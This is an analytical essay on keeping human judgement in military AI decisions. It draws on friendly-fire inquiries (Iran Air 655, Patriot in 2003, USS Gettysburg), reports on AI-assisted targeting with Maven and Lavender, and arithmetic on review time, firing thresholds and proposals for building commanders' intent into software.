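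Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes military wargaming with AI as fragmented and poorly measured, with "too little comparative evidence" to guide purchases. The company would gain from more such wargames, but its criticism is fair.

The Air Force's 97% and the Army's flawed plan are compatible, because the best DASH-3 tool did one narrow task with data that its developers had carefully prepared, while the War College's officers put open questions to a general model. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in earlier trials with theatre army staff, such models were unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography, and a plan for moving forces requires both. A headquarters that buys a planning tool because of the DASH-3 result would need people to prepare its data in the same way, and to do so again whenever the enemy, the weapons or the commander's aims change.

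## Air defence and targeting in combat

Crews who defend ships and bases against air attack have even less time to check a machine than the planners in the Air Force's trials. An attacker can arrive within minutes of appearing on radar, and a crew that waits too long may lose its ship. In 1988, 2003 and 2024, American crews shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. The inquiries show how people and machines used the time they had.

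### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing 290 people.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its data second by second, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew said. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments on it.

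| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required |
| 06:50 | Climbing through 6,160 feet at 34 miles | Reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
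| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet and climbing | Began reporting that it was descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet, 380 knots, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |

The report that the airliner was an F-14 began with one transponder reading. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar's query with a code, and the airliner sent only a code of the type that all aircraft use. An operator on Vincennes also saw a military code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console, but the separate device that read the codes stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds because he had to move it by hand. The device probably picked up the military code from an aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computers never attached that code to the airliner, but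 most people in the control room believed the report once "F-14" had gone out over the ship's internal voice network.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Captain Will Rogers's large screens could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude, which appeared only on small text readouts at the consoles. He relied on his crew to read them. In the last half-minute before he decided, one crewman kept calling out that the aircraft was descending. The crewman may have confused range with altitude, or under stress he may have perceived what he expected an attacking fighter to do. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Pentagon faulted the adviser for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles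 Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

Automation bias can't explain this, because the crew trusted each other over a machine that had the right answer. Lack of time was only part of the problem. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, though General George Crist, head of US Central Command, put the real decision window at under a minute. Reading one number off a console takes only a second or two, but Rogers was also directing a gun battle, with one of his two guns jammed and the ship turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

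Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had used only the data from his computers, he might not have fired. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had ignored repeated warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft.

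Whether a machine alone would have spared the airliner therefore depends on its firing rule. One automatic rule in force on Vincennes that day labelled unidentified aircraft as enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and Flight 655 was far below both figures. Under a rule to fire at anything from Iran that kept approaching and didn't answer, a machine would have shot the airliner down over a minute sooner than the crew did, since Rogers already had permission to fire at 20 miles. When a fight lasts a minute, the rule may matter more than the operator, which is one reason some people propose moving human control to an earlier stage.

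The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged it correctly. The captain noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat, and two of the crew recalled taking it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their decision was easier because Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for the ship. Still, their judgement suggests that the circumstances on Vincennes did more harm than simply having people in the loop did.

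### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show operators the result as icons on a screen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three aircrew.

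The crews accepted the labels, as they had been trained to do. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the system worked largely automatically and its operators learned to trust the software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

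A system can be both accurate and dangerous. Two shootings in 41,000 flights means that Patriot did not fire on more than 99.99% of them. But American units fired on only 11 objects in the war, so the two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. An operator who knew that nearly one engagement in five would be against a friendly aircraft would check the icon more carefully.

Hawley found that tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that the operators' training did not cover this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge of firing had also lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

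A suspicious crew would also have had trouble checking. The Defense Science Board found that the transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and that a battery's links to other units were so weak that it could be "very much alone". Of the limits described earlier, the tightest may have been the crew's connection to the outside world rather than the operator's reading speed.

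It is unclear how long the crews had to decide, because the Board's full report is classified and its public summary gives no timings. A machine acting alone would probably have fired on the same two aircraft, because it was the machine that misclassified them. It might also have fired on others, because the crews may have noticed and ignored other false missiles. The public accounts don't give a count of these, so we know that the operators failed twice to correct the machine's errors, but not how often they succeeded.

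The Board recommended giving operators more control, with displays and training to support it. It expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. Operators would have the least time to use that control in those conditions. In a third incident in the same war, a US pilot made the reverse mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

### Gettysburg in 2024

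On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier she was protecting. The jet's crew ejected and survived. The jet was returning from a mission against Houthi targets in Yemen, and the ship mistook it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) adds that the ship's missiles narrowly missed a second jet.

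Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, which blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long history of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to radio "Bittersweet", the Navy's call for possible friendly fire. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports the investigation's findings that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

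The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, lists three causes, all concerning people: the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group had trained together too little, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The summary does not describe what the ship's displays showed, so it doesn't show whether a machine alone would have done better. A machine relying on the same failed equipment could have made the same mistake. A dependable feed of the carrier's returning jets would have left a machine little reason to fire, but it would have helped the captain just as much.

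Inquiries like these are a poor guide to how often crews fail, because crews who correctly hold their fire are rarely investigated. They do show that the effect of removing the person from the decision would have varied, since it might have saved the airliner but probably not the Tornado.

### How Maven works

Planning strikes on ground targets usually allows more time for each decision, but may require hundreds of decisions a day. Before the US military had software for this, staff collected and processed data, sought permission, matched weapons to targets and granted permission by hand. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a description of that process as "riddled with inefficiencies".

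The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, puts these steps on one platform. It collects and combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a second-hand account, reports that US Central Command has 179 live feeds and that operators click through proposed targets in a tool called Target Workbench, approving or rejecting each one. The software can also find available weapons, calculate flying times and show which personnel are nearby.

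An officer who clicks to approve a target may be working in a cockpit arrangement, depending on what else the officer can consult, such as the raw video or the analyst who found the target.

The best-known claim about Maven comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) writes that about 20 people using the system did targeting work that took some 2,000 people in 2003. A 2026 CSET report repeats the comparison and describes the corps as having demonstrated it.

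A hundredfold saving in labour is plausible for collecting and matching data, which computers do well. But a demonstration is easier than a war, and computers and communications had improved in many other ways since 2003. The comparison also measures only the amount of work, not how many of the targets were correct. Some of the 2,000 people may have caught errors while handling the data, and cutting their jobs would remove those checks.

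Army Times reports that the corps wants the system and its users to eventually help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people split these evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision, enough time to read about 285 words but not to think about them. Many of the decisions would be smaller than approving a strike, such as picking a weapon.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

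The United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said US forces used the system to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Central Command claimed to have struck more than 5,000 after ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 by 28 March.

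| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | 5,000 | About 440 |
| Days 11–29 | 11,000 | About 320 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000 | About 220 |

The daily rates are rough because the totals are rounded minimums from different sources. They are also averages, which can hide busier days. At a press conference on 10 March, for example, an official said that day would be the most intense so far. Still, the first day's total was far above the later averages, and planners had had the most time to prepare for that day. The White House's count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 from Iran's industrial base. Factories and many headquarters do not move, so staff could have reviewed them weeks earlier.

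Officials have said less about the review itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, while AI could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds". His statement shows that policy required a person to decide, but not how long anyone spent on a target or what they looked at. DefenseScoop notes that Cooper did not name the systems involved, and that the military had reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude along with Maven. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, citing The Washington Post, says that the two systems suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If so, the software's ranking determined which targets officers considered first.

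The White House said that all the targets were legitimate. The New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, according to the Arms Control Association, and critics blamed an overreliance on AI. There is good evidence of both the damage and the use of AI, but it does not prove that AI caused the damage. Strikes can also destroy civilian buildings because a map is out of date, a weapon misses its aim point or a commander deliberately chooses to hit them. Investigators could test the critics' claim by checking, for each disputed strike, what the software proposed and what the reviewer saw and changed.

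AI also helped aircrews survive, by the military's account. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. People had taken 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret warnings of Iranian threats to a crew. AI tools that converted the data to a lower classification cut this to two or three seconds, with people on the loop. The added speed takes little judgement away from people, because the crew still decides what to do with the warning. Conley mentioned data on the aircraft saved but gave no number.

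### Twenty seconds a target

The most serious allegation about hurried review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, relying on several sources in Israeli intelligence (Fortune, 2024). According to the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of Gazans, and early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing, and called people like himself a "rubber stamp". Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said the check took "just a few seconds".

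The Israeli army denies this. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army also rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools form part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people.

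The army's first statement describes what analysts are supposed to do, and the sources describe what they say happened, so both could be true if officers ignored the rule. The sources are anonymous, and the figure of 20 seconds is one man's account of his own practice, not a measured average. The figure has some indirect support. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

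If the account is accurate, the content of the check is more troubling than its length. Checking that a target is male can catch the machine's mistake only when it has marked a woman. If it has marked the wrong man, perhaps because he shares a fighter's name or now uses the fighter's old telephone, the check will miss the error. Spending longer confirming the target's sex would not show whether he belonged to Hamas.

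### The hours behind a strike rate

The time that review needs is easy to work out. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 targets take 500 person-hours:

person-hours = targets × minutes per target ÷ 60 = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 60 = 500

Suppose each reviewer works a 12-hour shift and spends 70% of it on reviews, to leave room for breaks, handovers and bursts of work. That gives 8.4 hours of review per person per day.

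| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 60 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | About 240 |

Requiring two people to review each target independently doubles these numbers. Sixty trained reviewers is a large team, but possible for a major headquarters. Adding staff helps here because different people can review different targets at the same time. It would not have given Captain Rogers more time, because he had a single decision to make as the airliner approached.

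Authority is harder to divide than labour. A commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets personally in a 12-hour day would have an average of about 43 seconds for each. The commander therefore has to delegate, approve targets in groups or rely on a subordinate's summary. When the commander approves groups or relies on summaries, the formal approval is little evidence of who examined each target.

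The same arithmetic can test an official claim. A team of 20 with 8.4 hours each could give 1,000 targets an average of about 10 minutes, so a claim by its headquarters that every target had received half an hour on the day of the strike would be false. But over the whole of Epic Fury, at an average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 people could have spent almost 30 minutes on each. The strike rate alone therefore does not prove that review was careless.

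An adequate number of hours also does not prove careful review. One headquarters might spend 500 person-hours on 900 fixed sites at 10 minutes each and 100 difficult cases at three and a half hours each. In another, reviewers might spend half an hour on every target reading a summary written by the software that proposed it. They would have no better chance of noticing a missing report than someone who read the summary in a minute. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a radar is still where a colleague studied it last week, however, may be doing the job well.

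A count of the targets that reviewers rejected, with their reasons, would be more informative than the hours. A low count could still mean either that the machine is very good or that nobody is really checking. To find out which, a headquarters would have to recheck a random sample of approved targets, using analysts who have the original intelligence and don't know what the machine recommended.

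## Deciding in advance, or letting the machine lead

A headquarters can add reviewers when its decisions can wait. When they can't, overloaded officers will improvise ways to keep up, which Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, expect to do more harm than good. They compare such officers to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who stuffs chocolates into her hat when a conveyor belt delivers them faster than she can wrap them.

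An officer might bundle decisions by approving 50 strikes as one plan, or accept recommendations without following the review procedure. She might also change the system's settings without permission to show her less detail or handle more cases by itself. Each of these clears the backlog while officially keeping a person in the loop. Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal systems that act without human approval are probably inevitable. They base this forecast on psychological theory and published interviews about Lavender, not on an experiment, so it is plausible but untested.

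Armed forces could plan for overload instead of leaving officers to improvise. People could decide beforehand, build their choices into every stage of the software, take orders from the machine, or accept a slower pace.

### Setting the trigger beforehand

White (2026), deputy director of the War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argues that armed forces are already replacing Boyd's loop with "predict-act". In the first stage, software merges observing and orienting by giving the commander a finished picture, as the F-35 does for its pilot. In the second, it forecasts the enemy's moves. In the last, it gives each forecast a confidence score and acts once the score passes a threshold that a person set earlier. White's examples include the automatic modes of air defences such as Aegis and Phalanx, and small attack drones in Ukraine that steer themselves to the target despite heavy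 jamming.

Choosing the threshold means weighing two mistakes against each other. Let W be the harm from firing at something harmless, M the harm from holding fire against a real attack, and p the chance that the attack is real. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected harm of pM. Firing is the better bet when p is above:

threshold = W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 90%. If a missed attack could sink a ship, while a wrong shot would only destroy an uncrewed drone, the missed attack might be 99 times as bad, and the threshold would fall to 1%. Following the same logic, White advises commanders to demand near-certainty in a confrontation short of war, where a mistake could start a war, and to accept less in a fast defensive fight.

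Deciding beforehand gives people time that they won't have during the fight. A staff and its lawyers can argue over a firing rule for a week and test it on recordings of past incidents, including Flight 655. The work also doesn't grow with the number of attacks. Forty hours of preparation for 1,000 engagements comes to 2.4 minutes for each.

### When the rule meets something new

A threshold works only if the scores are right. Suppose engineers train an air-defence program on wartime data, in which half of all unidentified aircraft are hostile, and its 95% scores are right 95% of the time. Then a ceasefire begins, and only one unidentified aircraft in 100 is hostile. In the wartime data, the odds that an aircraft was hostile started even, and the evidence behind a 95% score raised them to 19 to 1. During the ceasefire the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same evidence raises them only to 19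 to 99, a probability of about 16%. The screen still shows 95%, but roughly five out of six aircraft with that score are harmless. A reader commenting on White's essay called such confidence "calcified history", because it reflects assumptions people made months or years before.

Engineers can correct for a ceasefire if they think of it, but a rule can also fail when the software's confidence score is right. Suppose that before an operation, the major from the launcher example writes an order to strike any vehicle that the software identifies as an enemy launcher with at least 95% confidence, provided no civilian building is within 300 metres. That night, friendly special forces capture a launcher and drive it towards their own lines. The software correctly identifies the launcher with 99% confidence and no building is nearby, so the strike goes ahead and kills the team.

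A higher threshold would not have saved the friendly crew in the captured launcher. The score measured whether the vehicle was a launcher, and nothing in the rule covered who was driving it. An officer watching the video might have known about the raid, or at least wondered why an enemy launcher was heading for friendly lines. The major can add a clause about captured vehicles, but the next case the rule misses may be an enemy crew trying to surrender. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that people must still interpret a learning system's output because specifying every contingency would take too long.

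White suggests that teams try to fool their own systems before an enemy does, and that staffs sometimes reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. White also suggests that a system default to restraint when it is uncertain, for example by standing by without firing. This default would help with an aircraft that behaves strangely, but the software registered no uncertainty about the captured launcher. Holding fire also isn't the cautious choice for a ship under missile attack.

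An enemy who works out the rule can also exploit it by parking launchers within 300 metres of clinics or sending decoys that score above the threshold. If Hill and Gerras are right about improvisation, a tired officer may lower the threshold during a battle. A headquarters that relies on thresholds therefore needs to control who can change them and record each change.

### Building human choices into the software

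If a commander approves only the final strike, software may already have made the important decisions. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that algorithms could position forces and rank targets well before a person has to approve anything. If software had sent the major's tanker away an hour earlier, for instance, her fighters might have had enough fuel for only one of the three plans. But if she had to approve every such step, she would lose the benefit of the machine's speed.

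Their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control or SYNTHComm, would translate a commander's intent and limits into constraints and weights that shape every automated decision. They describe it in terms borrowed from signal processing. A(f) is the system's own behaviour, divided by frequency, f, or how quickly each part of it changes. Goals and policy change slowly, while reactions to local events change fast. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and S(f) is the behaviour that results. If the weighting works like an ordinary filter, then:

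S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Suppose a search drone would swerve 10 kilometres towards every new radar contact. If its mission had a weight of 1 and its reactions a weight of 0.3, it would continue its search and swerve only 3 kilometres.

So far the equation is more of an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of an instruction such as "keep the road by the clinic open". They define S(f) as the resulting behaviour in the text, but as supervisory constraints in the figure caption. The analogy can also mislead, because the arrival of an ambulance is a sudden change, and a filter that dampens sudden changes could dampen the response to it. Annett and Giordano would let the weights vary with context, but then someone has to know beforehand which changes will matter, the same problem that made the major's rule fail. They report no test of the system.

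SYNTHComm could add to the load it is meant to relieve, depending on the version. An earlier outline in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) included mandatory human checkpoints at set points of escalation and auditable logs. They argued that friction had traditionally forced people to pause and reflect, and that AI was removing it.

Checkpoints restore some of that friction, but they take up the major's time. Suppose she handles 20 strike decisions an hour, each with three checkpoints of 40 seconds. She is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, a utilisation of 67%. The queueing model used earlier for drones gives a time of about two minutes from request to answer for each checkpoint, or six minutes per decision. A fourth checkpoint raises her utilisation to 89%, and each decision then spends about 24 minutes at checkpoints. Splitting one two-minute approval into three 40-second checks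 would leave her load unchanged only if she never had to remind herself what the case was about.

The later version does not stop the machine for approval and moves most of the work to the people who write the constraints. Annett and Giordano expect the controls to become denser and more precise as direct human interaction decreases, so people have to write and test more beforehand if the machine is to do more alone. The extra preparation is worthwhile for a mission that stays the same for months. But if the commander's aims change during a battle, someone has to rewrite the constraints under the time pressure the scheme was supposed to remove.

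### Taking orders from the machine

Sparrow and Henschke's case for minotaur teams starts from the physical limits of robots. Software can already rank targets and choose routes for ships, but robots still struggle to handle objects or move through cluttered places. Drones make robots look more capable than they are, because flying avoids obstacles such as mud and stairs. On land, people still have to carry and load ammunition, build defences and clear buildings. If machines are better at the thinking and people are better at the physical work, a minotaur team is the efficient choice.

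Software already directs workers in Amazon's warehouses. It chooses to store goods wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers could not find a product without the device that shows them where to go. A gun crew could work similarly if software chose the targets and aimed the gun while people towed and loaded it.

An army might end up with minotaur teams, in which machines direct people, without deciding to. Suppose a soldier's headset recommends which doorway to watch, and the advice is usually right because it draws on many sensors. Ignoring it would endanger the rest of the squad, so soldiers gradually come to treat it as an order. Sparrow and Henschke also see a strong ethical case for minotaur teams, since a machine that tracks friendly units could prevent friendly fire, and finding targets faster gives the enemy less chance to shoot.

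Sparrow and Henschke set out to refute Scharre's view that people should stay in charge because machines cope poorly with unexpected situations and moral judgements. They reply that the setting often makes those judgements easy. In a particular area, they argue, every enemy submarine or tank may be a legitimate target, and existing software can tell these from civilian objects. Their answer is good for submarines in the open sea but much weaker for a launcher beside a clinic or a suspected fighter in a crowded city, where deciding what counts as a legitimate target is the hard part.

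The warehouse comparison has another weakness. Amazon's software can track where everything is because it assigns each item its place. In battle, the machine depends on sensors and soldiers' reports. A squad that finds a bridge destroyed has to report it, and if the headset accepts only "done" or "not done", the machine may keep sending squads to the same bridge. Internal bandwidth limits minotaur teams too, because the machine needs to receive whatever the soldiers learn, even though each soldier needs to understand only one instruction at a time.

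Soldiers are also supposed to refuse unlawful orders, which would make them the last check on a machine's mistake. Johnson doubts that this check would be reliable. He argues that people may come to see AI as an authority and follow it even when they have information that should stop them. A squad that knows only its own task would have little such information.

Sparrow and Henschke worry that sending people to their deaths on a machine's orders treats them as mere tools, though they admit that human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes. They expect the law to assign responsibility for a machine's orders to someone further up the chain of command. Armies that reject minotaurs would need better robots, but software that lets robots cope with a muddy field might also make machines better commanders.

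### Accepting a slower pace

Johnson's reading of Boyd focuses on orienting, whereas armed forces often cite Boyd as a reason to speed up. In the fuller version of the loop, which Boyd presented in 1995, orienting influences all the other steps. It draws on culture, experience and new information, and it affects both what a commander notices and what she decides. An officer who remembers that the enemy used a dummy launcher last month will look for different things in the drone video than one who doesn't.

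On this reading, a machine that delivers pictures and plans faster may not improve a commander's orientation, and may leave her less time for it. Johnson criticises the focus on speed but doesn't propose a speed limit. Accepting a slower pace could mean setting a minimum review time for some kinds of strike, or capping the number of targets per day.

A simple model shows when that would pay. A plan succeeds if it is both in time and sound:

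chance of success = chance the plan is in time × chance it is sound

Suppose a headquarters can spend five minutes on a plan that is sound 70% of the time, or 20 minutes on one that is sound 90% of the time. The launcher is equally likely to leave at any moment within a certain period.

| Launcher leaves within | Success with the 5-minute plan | Success with the 20-minute plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64% | 60% |
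| 2 hours | 67% | 75% |

Speed is worth more when the situation changes quickly. In the table, a late strike and an unsound one are equally bad. But if an unsound strike could hit the clinic, the slower plan may be better even in the first row.

Johnson argues from theory rather than from measurements of slow and fast headquarters. He acknowledges that critics call the OODA loop too simple and hard to test, but defends it as a helpful analogy. He wrote in 2022 that narrow AI could not cope with novel situations as people can. Since then, the best DASH-3 tool has planned better than people on problems new to them, though with carefully prepared data.

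The main objection is that an enemy may not slow down. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre asks how a country should respond if its rival's machines make worse decisions but faster. He sees pressure on each side to speed up to keep pace. The Modern War Institute essay on strategic centaurs warns that a side which falls behind may never catch up, but also that a perceived advantage in moving first could lead commanders to use force too early.

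Automating one task can lead to automating the next, even without a rival. Once software finds targets in seconds, the officer who approves them becomes the slowest step, so her job is the next candidate for automation. White thinks armed forces are moving through these stages out of necessity and often without noticing.

Both Scharre and White fear a "flash war", similar to the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. White blames that crash on competing trading programs, which wiped out roughly a trillion dollars of value in minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, but ships sunk in a flash war would stay lost. An exchange can also halt trading for everyone, whereas nobody can halt both armies in a war, so each side would have to trust the other to slow down or be able to survive being slower. A country whose forces are dispersed and well protected can wait to find out whether an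 attack is real, because the first strike won't destroy its ability to respond.

Waiting may also help a commander find out whether her own machine is working. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that as military AI grows more complex, it becomes harder to tell enemy interference from an ordinary system failure. If the system acts within seconds, she has no time to find out which has occurred.

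### From missile defence to strategy

None of these writers compares the four responses in a trial. The table is a judgement based on how each one works.

| Response | Work beforehand | Attention during the fight | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | Heavy | Little, until something unforeseen happens | Missile defence |
| Choices built into the software | Very heavy | Little without checkpoints, a lot with them | Long missions with stable aims |
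| Machine directs people | Moderate | One task at a time, with little view of the whole | Supply, gun crews, perhaps squads |
| Slower pace | Little | Long and concentrated | Strategy |

Missile defence crews can rarely slow the pace. A hypersonic missile covers about 100 kilometres a minute, so a crew that first detects one at 300 kilometres has about three minutes. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) ask whether a person who controls only the planning of the automation would do better in such conditions than one who can start and stop it, and say there is no clear answer yet. Rules set beforehand are still the most plausible response, because a crew facing several missiles with three minutes to act can do little more than approve what the machine proposes.

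The major's strike on the launcher falls in between. She has time to choose a plan but not to check every assumption, so she could set firm limits beforehand, such as a minimum distance from the clinic, and use her time for whatever the limits don't cover. The machine could direct the tanker and the ground crews without her approval.

The Modern War Institute essay says minotaur teams may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, but commanders should resist them at the strategic level because an AI general would raise moral questions that data can't fully settle. Decisions to start a war or accept a ceasefire also usually leave people hours or days to debate them.

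The levels are hard to keep apart, however. Sparrow and Henschke point out that a squad under a machine's orders is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands that machine, the larger unit may be a centaur. A more serious objection, from Johnson, is that tactical decisions have strategic effects, so confining AI to the lower levels won't contain the consequences. Shooting down a reconnaissance aircraft during a border crisis is a tactical decision that a missile battery makes in seconds, but it could start a war.

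The people managing the crisis should therefore set the threshold for that battery, because they know how much harm a wrong shot would do. This fits a principle of Boyd's that Johnson quotes, that lower levels can work at a faster rhythm, but only within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the whole force loses cohesion. The battery can fire in seconds under a threshold that its government reviews every day.

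Better data can tempt senior officers to go further and make the small decisions themselves. Johnson calls them "tactical generals", and warns that their subordinates would lose the practice they need when jamming cuts the link. The small decisions would also take up the generals' attention. A general who spends ten minutes watching a single squad's video has ten minutes less to consider whether the battery's threshold still suits the crisis.
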